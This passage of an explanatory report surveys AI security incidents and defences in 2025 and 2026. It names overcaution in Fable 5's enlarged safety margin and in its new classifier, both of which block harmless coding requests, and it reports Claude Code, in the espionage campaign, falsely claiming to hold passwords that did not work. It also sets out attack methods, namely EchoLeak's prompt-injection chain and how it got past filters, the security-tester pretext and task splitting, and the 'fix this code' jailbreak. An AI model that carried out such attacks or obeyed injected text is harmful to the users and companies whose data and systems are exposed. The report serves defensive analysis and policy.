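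Part of the explanation may be that the company started too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the launch announcement that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the new model still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Hacking is also unusually hard to separate from useful work, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it. Bengio and colleagues make this point about programming in general, and note that developers lose commercially valuable abilities when they filter too much.

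Research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues suggests that filtering training data works better against complex tasks, such as helping to build a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It also suggests that filtering withstands later tampering better than unlearning does. The UK AI Security Institute saw early signs that removing some sources can prevent a harmful ability while preserving harmless ones, but thought it unclear how precise the method could be. Nobody can be sure of having removed all the harmful material from training collections as large as those of leading models.

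### The case for open release

Moonshot defended open release on security grounds, arguing that an open model lets more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital or small company may be unable to send its code to a foreign provider or pay for the best hosted model. The UK AI Security Institute says openness also spreads control over the technology, encourages competition and lets more outsiders examine it.

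Research on adversarial attacks depends heavily on open models, as the work on adversarial suffixes did. Bengio and colleagues count reproducible research among the main benefits of open weights, and note that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques that researchers first developed on open ones.

Attackers also benefit from access to open weights, and how much they gain depends on what they could get elsewhere. If they can get the same help from a slightly weaker hosted model after a 15-minute jailbreak, releasing the weights adds little danger. Moonshot's standard compares its model with the most capable ones, which is the wrong comparison when those models are well guarded. An open model less capable than Claude Fable 5 can still give an attacker more help than Claude's classifiers would let through.

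In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a hosted model therefore mostly delay when a dangerous ability becomes widely available. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which software companies can repair flaws and governments can prepare. A few months may be enough to fix a widely used program once a model has found a flaw in it, but are much less likely to be enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine. The case for removing dangerous material before release is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking. Filtering also affects ordinary users least in biology.

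## Attacks on and through AI agents, 2025–2026

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code terminal. A dangerous answer from a chatbot does no harm until somebody reads it and acts on it, but an agent can act immediately. By 2025 companies were selling agents that wrote software, dealt with email and searched an employer's files.

### What changes when a model can act

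An agent works in a loop. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to open a file or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. An attack that would make a chatbot write harmful text can therefore make an agent send a file or run a command, possibly before anyone sees it.

The attacker may also need only a single mistake by the agent to steal, for example, a company's customer list. Every page, email or file the agent opens during a long task is another place to hide an instruction, as Greshake and colleagues did with Bing Chat.

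The best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 differ in who instructed the AI. In EchoLeak, the instructions came from a stranger's email, while in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, they came from the user. In the Binance theft, the intruders had already taken over an employee's computer, and it is still unclear how they used the company's AI tool.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, documents and chats and adding the relevant passages to the model's input. Since anyone can send an employee an email, a stranger can put text among those passages. Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found a way to use this to steal data and called it EchoLeak. The attack had four steps:

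1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and its search picks up the email along with confidential material.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes some of the confidential material into a web address in its reply.
4. The employee's browser requests that address automatically, as it would to display an image, and so delivers the material to the attacker.

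The last two steps resemble the image leak that Microsoft had fixed in Bing Chat in 2023 by letting the browser load images from only a few trusted addresses. Copilot had a similar list of trusted addresses, a classifier for injected instructions, and a filter that removed links to outside sites. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past all three. The classifier missed the email because it read like advice to its human recipient, and the filter missed links written in an unusual way. The trusted list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data could reach the attacker through that service.

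The researchers called this the first "zero-click" attack on an AI product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The employee had to use Copilot after the email arrived, but did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

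Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft had finished fixing it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had used the flaw in a real attack. This is reassuring, though a victim probably wouldn't have noticed an attack.

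Copilot was barely an agent in this case, since it only searched and replied. A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research, which browses the web by itself for minutes at a time. If a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail, hidden text in an email could make it search the inbox for sensitive data and leak the data by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of victims here either.

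### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a hacking campaign in which its programming agent, Claude Code, carried out most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

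The hackers were Claude's users and gave it instructions directly rather than hiding them in a document, so this was a jailbreak and not a prompt injection. They told Claude it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that would be normal in such a test. This pretext is hard to guard against because real security firms use the same tools in the same way, and a model cannot tell from the commands whether the network's owner has agreed to the test.

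The hackers chose the targets. Claude then looked for weak points in each network, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by its likely value. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic said people stepped in at only four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from looking around to breaking in.

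The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it was measured. If it is a share of the steps, the few that people took may have included all the difficult decisions. Claude also made mistakes that the hackers had to catch. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic thought such errors were still an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

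Several security researchers doubted the announcement. Kevin Beaumont objected that it included no indicators of compromise, the traces, such as network addresses, that other companies need to look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, when ordinary users got refusals and made-up answers. Critics also pointed out that the hackers had mostly used well-known, freely available tools and had broken into few of their targets. Anthropic later corrected the announcement's figure of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

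The complaint about missing evidence is fair, because only Anthropic had the full logs, and a company that sells AI for cyber defence benefits from a story about powerful AI attackers. Tentler's objection is weaker. False pretexts had been getting past refusals since the first DAN prompts, and models' ability to carry out long attacks has since become easier to document. In the 2026 government tests of Kimi K3, the best American models completed most of a simulated attack on a corporate network. A mostly automated break-in is therefore feasible now, though this does not confirm Anthropic's figure for the 2025 campaign.

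### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, probably the largest theft of its kind. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

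Binance published its first findings on 3 November, and Markovic (2026) describes them in detail in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*. In June, an engineer who worked on the systems behind the exchange's wallets installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, while looking for a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

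In September they approached a second engineer through a real recruitment site. After interviews with people posing as a personnel officer and the head of a fictitious company, he downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security programs did not recognise.

On 20 October, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools from the second engineer's computer to gain control of two more computers. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June, and on it they found a token that let them run their own programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they used the token to run a program that got Binance's signing service to approve transfers. The first five wallets lost 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

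Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reports no evidence that any private keys leaked. The attackers did not need the keys, because they could give orders to the system that used them. By 3 November, companies that issue or handle cryptocurrencies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

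Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. The other steps relied on a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and a token with too many permissions. "None of it required a model," Segal told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal said experts had spent years asking what hackers could do with AI but had largely ignored what hackers could do with the AI tools a company already uses.

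Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it has a commercial interest in the subject of fake interviews. But Segal's argument fits the published timeline. North Korean hackers had used false job offers for years, and Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, some also involving fake interviews. Segal showed that these steps did not depend on AI, but not that the attackers worked without it.

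Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out the main gap in the company's account, which does not explain how the attackers used the AI tool to reach the other two computers. They may have fed it deceptive text, as in a prompt injection. They may equally have given it ordinary instructions from the account of an employee who was allowed to use it. In that second case, the model would have behaved as intended, and the fault would have been in the tool's access.

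Binance has given the second explanation some support. In late November its co-chief executive, Yi He, said the theft might be connected to overly broad access granted while the company was introducing AI tools. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) adds that the final technical cause was still unknown. Until Binance explains more, the theft is evidence that giving an AI tool wide access is dangerous, but not that an adversarial attack on a language model succeeded.

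### How often attacks succeed

The best public data on how often attacks on agents work come from contests and from tests by AI companies, since none of these incidents shows a success rate. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 30.

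Attackers can try again when an attempt fails. Bengio and colleagues also collected the success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates had fallen slightly, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" for any input designed to get round a model's safeguards, including what others call jailbreaks, so the figures do not show how often attacks hidden in emails succeed.

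The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple if every attempt has the same chance p and no attempt affects another. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of at least one success. A 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts corresponds to a 6.7% chance on each.

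Real attempts do not behave quite like this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document on safety tests that it published with the model in November 2025, gives results from a Gray Swan test for one, ten and 100 attempts. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the first result:

| Attempts | Attacker succeeded at least once | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
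| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts and badly wrong for 100. A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack never works on half of an agent's tasks and has a 10% chance of working on each attempt at the other half. The average chance on the first attempt is 5%, as before. The attacker will have succeeded on about 33% of all tasks after ten attempts and almost exactly 50% after 100, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

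Other kinds of dependence between attempts can raise or lower the success rate. An attacker who sees how the agent responds can improve the next attempt, which makes it more likely to succeed. If the attacker resends text that failed, it will probably fail again, because the model is the same. For the same reason, a thousand copies of one email sent to employees who use the same assistant are closer to one attempt than to a thousand independent ones, but if the text works, it may work on many of them. The company may also notice the failed attempts and block the sender.

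Opus 4.5 did comparatively well. In the same test, attackers given ten attempts succeeded roughly 60% of the time against that month's leading OpenAI and Google models.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that attackers' success depends heavily on the agent's task. In a coding test, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached about 79% after only eight attempts.

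These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test probably had very few scenarios, and the benefit of the safeguards is uncertain. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since. The results still show why a buyer should ask how often attacks succeed in the setting where the agent will work, and how many attempts that rate covers. An average across settings could hide the difference between coding, where the model resisted every attack, and operating a computer, where attacks succeeded in most scenarios.

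### Limiting what an agent may do

Developers can lower these rates by training the model to ignore injected instructions or by adding classifiers, but adaptive attacks have broken most published defences of this kind. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended designing the surrounding software so that little can happen when the model follows the wrong instructions.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes EchoLeak to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the attacker from stealing data by this route. For example, Copilot could have kept searching confidential files and reading outside email without enabling this theft if its replies had been unable to trigger a request to an outside server.

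In October 2025 Meta turned a similar idea into a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. An agent working without human supervision should do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, or change things and communicate externally. If an agent needs to do all three, a person should check its actions.

The restriction can also depend on what the agent has read. An assistant might be allowed to send messages until it opens an email from a stranger, and after that only to write drafts. This rule is easy to enforce because the software can record where a text came from without judging whether it is malicious. But it rules out much of what people want from an email assistant, such as replying to a new customer, which requires reading a stranger's message and then sending one.

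In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google or ETH Zurich, tried to preserve more of an agent's usefulness. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models. If a user asks it to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, the first model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. The second model reads the notes and extracts the two details, but has no tools. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes.

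The hidden sentence could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before sending the document, it checks the address against rules written in advance. If the rules do not allow that address, CaMeL stops or asks the user. This is closer to a parameterised query than any marker in a prompt is, because the untrusted text can only supply values to a fixed program.

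On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The difference of seven percentage points is modest, but it is an average over tasks that mostly suit a fixed plan. A task such as "Deal with the requests in my inbox" suits one badly, because the steps are in the emails. CaMeL also does not prevent injected text from falsifying a summary, since writing a summary requires no forbidden action. In addition, somebody has to write and maintain the security rules. If the rules are so strict that users have to keep granting permission, they may start approving requests without reading them.

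Limiting access makes work less convenient in ordinary companies too. Binance had loosened some employees' permissions during its 2026 push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). After the theft, it decided to give people only the information their jobs required and to invite three outside firms to audit its security. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

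Some restrictions have almost no drawbacks. Segal's main advice to programmers was to run unfamiliar code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards, and never on a work computer. An agent that writes and runs code can also work in a virtual machine, one that holds no passwords and has only the network connections the agent needs.

None of this would have stopped the espionage campaign. The hackers set up Claude Code themselves and decided which tools it could use, so they had no reason to restrict it. A company in Anthropic's position has to recognise the misuse from the requests it receives. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

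## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, three days after the model went on sale. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls in this way. The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity.

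### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its safeguards as the strongest the company had ever applied.

On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* summarises a Wall Street Journal account in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.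 The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump soon approved the decision.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at about 5.30 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was.

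American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreign customers living there and many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and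 Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon's report remains unpublished, and most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work on security at Microsoft. Anthropic showed her the report to get her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

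Willison (2026) quotes her description of the method. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable to review both for security problems. Fable refused, but when they then asked it to fix the code, it did. In several further manual steps, they turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a repair also shows an attacker where the flaw was. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that this caused the concern. Fable's safeguards treated requests to find flaws differently from requests to fix them, although both required much the same work.

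Anthropic adds that in one case the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos unusual. It also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

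Anthropic had much to gain from this conclusion, since it was trying to get its best product back on sale while preparing to list its shares. Its comparison is specific enough to check, but only by people who have the report. Public accounts contain little about what the other companies told officials.

Independent tests of Fable's safeguards had mixed results. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. CNAS does not describe this jailbreak as universal, so it does not contradict Anthropic's claim. FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Fable was far harder to break than some rivals, but this finding dates from July, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, so it does not show how well the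 June version would have held up.

### The government's case

In his first letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them from someone else, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. He cited laws that allow the government to control civilian technology with such uses. But he did not explain why these two models needed the restrictions, according to News Times.

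An anonymous official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Officials did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

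A short pause while engineers investigated would have been a reasonable precaution even if the flaws in the Amazon report were unimportant. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable had the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If one team could get past them within two days of release, another might soon get further.

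The way the government imposed the pause is harder to justify. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Another source told Axios only that the government had received several notices of the release and had not objected. Even by the second account, officials could have raised concerns earlier about putting a Mythos-level model on general sale.

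Amazon declined to discuss its part. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a financial reason not to damage it, so it is less likely that Amazon raised the alarm merely to hurt a rival.

### Protests and suspicions of politics

Many security professionals thought the government had misunderstood the report. Moussouris argued that finding and fixing flaws is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and that trying to stop Fable from doing it "would only weaken the model for defense". She compared the order to American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, when a campaigner printed three lines of encryption code on T-shirts and encouraged people to wear them across the border.

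Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. More than 80 people had signed it by Sunday 14 June, and Kahn counted about 100 the next day, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google. The signatories argued that defenders were losing a useful tool while attackers could use other models, some of them Chinese and free to download. Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that defenders were "in a race right now to fix these bugs".

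If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, the protesters were right about the Amazon technique. They went too far in writing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. The better argument for releasing Fable was that nobody had shown that users could get around its safeguards to use those abilities.

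Others suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. The flyingpenguin blog post *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* argued that a control with a real security purpose would cover a capability wherever it occurred, but this one covered only one company and left GPT-5.5 alone. Kahn recounts that an unnamed source gave Axios some support for this suspicion, saying that Anthropic might have made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". It had not helped that Chris Krebs, a cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis.

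These remarks suggest that politics affected how officials received Anthropic's defence, but they are weaker evidence that politics caused the order. Private companies raised the alarm, and a rule based on capability would also have affected only Anthropic if, as officials believed, Fable was the only model that capable on general sale.

Without a public explanation, the motive was harder to judge. On 18 June House members from both parties asked the administration what its reasons were and whether other companies should expect the same treatment, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration under President George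 W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's main technical defence was that the jailbreak had reached only a "safety margin" around the dangerous requests. Fable has safety classifiers for cybersecurity, of the kind Anthropic had already built for weapons. Anthropic sorts requests to them into four categories:

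- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or breaking into a network, which professionals also do when testing a client's defences. Fable blocks these too, because Anthropic cannot yet tell reliably who has permission.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable allows many of these requests but blocks a large share of them.
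- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing simple or already identified flaws, which Fable should allow.

The blocked requests in the last two categories make up the safety margin. Anthropic knows that most of them are harmless, and blocks them so that a small mistake by the classifier does not let a dangerous request through.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, and only requests above 70 are dangerous. If Anthropic blocked only requests above 70, an attacker whose rewording lowered scores by 15 points could get an answer to a request rated 80. If Anthropic blocks everything above 40, that request still scores 65 after the rewording, and Fable refuses it. The same rewording would get an answer to a request rated 50, but that request isn't dangerous. To get an answer to a dangerous request, the attacker would need a trick that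 lowers scores by at least 30 points.

This protection inconveniences honest users whenever they ask something that scores between 40 and 70. It also depends on most tricks being fairly weak. In this example, a universal jailbreak would lower nearly every score by a large amount, and no tolerable margin would stop it.

Anthropic made Fable's margin much larger than that of any earlier model. According to the open letter, security professionals joked about the resulting refusals on launch day. CNAS attributes developers' caution to advances in jailbreaking. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack on hosted models. Such models normally reveal only whether they refused, not how close an attempt came to succeeding. The method extracts a gradual signal from these refusals and uses it to improve the attack. In April the institute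 found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Anthropic never expected to stop every jailbreak. *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that, in a statement on the day of the order, the company described its strategy as "defense in depth", which meant making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and using monitoring to catch the attacks that got through. The company had therefore planned for a narrow jailbreak like the one three days after release, but it had evidently not persuaded officials beforehand to accept one.

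The safety margin explains most of the Amazon report. Fixing code is benign, finding flaws that other models can find is a low-risk use, and the researchers got Fable to find flaws by asking it to fix code. The single exploit demonstration is harder to explain, because Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use and says that Fable blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic can reply that a much smaller model could write the same demonstration, so an attacker gained nothing from it. But even if the breach could do little harm, it may still have gone outside the margin.

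### The repair and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to detect the reported technique. Anthropic announced that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop reported 99.9%. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not variations on it. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable, so even after the repair, an attacker whose request goes to Opus may still get what he wanted unless Opus refuses. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was harmless, blocking it made the public little safer.

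The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would make the model less useful for defence, and in July she complained on the Luta Security blog that the restored model was still slowing defenders down. Her prediction was partly right, but her claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour looks too strong if the 99% figure holds.

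Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's own tests, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls and had no obvious reason to flatter the company. However, the quoted words are Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and Lutnick's public statement mentioned only two weeks of work "to analyze and approve Fable 5". If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, its view supports Anthropic's claim that the suspension was unnecessary.

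### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of a common standard. Developers could not agree on which jailbreaks to repair first, and governments had no agreed point at which to act. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July published an early version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria:

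1. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, four, is for help that would significantly speed up even an expert and could have severe consequences.
2. *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
3. *Ease of weaponisation* is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack, once the attacker knows it.
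4. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

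Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner available to attackers already detects the flaw.

CNAS had proposed its own criteria four days before the controls ended. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it has spread. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or lasts through a long conversation or agent task. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately, although a jailbreak that lasts through a long task would be much more useful for attacking a network.

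### Scoring the Amazon report

The following table applies Anthropic's scale to the Amazon report. The scores are inferences from what each side said in public.

| Criterion | Based on Anthropic's account | Based on officials' concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models could do the same | Above zero, because the safeguards on an unusually capable model had failed |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked one kind of routine task | Higher, because it worked on several flaws and might work on harder ones |
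| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly low, because people had to write the test scripts in several steps | High, because an ordinary request was enough and the model once wrote an exploit itself |
| Discoverability | High | High |

The two sides would have little reason to disagree about the last row. Amazon kept its report confidential, which would normally mean a low score, but many programmers would make the same request by accident. Newspapers also reported the technique after 15 June.

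On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain in the first row is zero, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other three rows. If officials could show even a small gain, those rows would count, and the level would rise because the technique is easy to find and use.

Officials could also object that the first criterion compares what the jailbroken model actually did with what other tools can do, while they were worried about what Fable might do next, once somebody had found a way past its safeguards. To settle that, testers would have to try the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Success would mean a high capability gain, and failure would be good evidence for Anthropic's view. Testing the code that Moussouris described could not settle this, because weaker models could also find its known and planted flaws.

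Anthropic's draft therefore favours Anthropic in this case, which is a reason for somebody else to control the final version. The rule is still sensible, because without it a government could ban a model for giving help that anyone can get from a dozen others. Under the rule, the two sides would also have had to argue about a question that a laboratory could test, perhaps within days.

### Testing before release, to December 2026

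The government already had a policy for such cases when it suspended Fable. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of the most advanced models before release. The order gave federal agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities, and it set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Axios reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had made sure the order did not require licences, which he thought would let the largest companies shape the rules in their own favour.

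Ten days later the Commerce Department required one company to obtain a licence. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to defy the White House. An official said any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* called export controls a "blunt tool". The partial approval of 26 June left open the legal questions about using them.

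Anthropic made four promises to the government when the controls ended. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It would tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing. It would provide researchers and computing power for joint work, and it would help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years. The company also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

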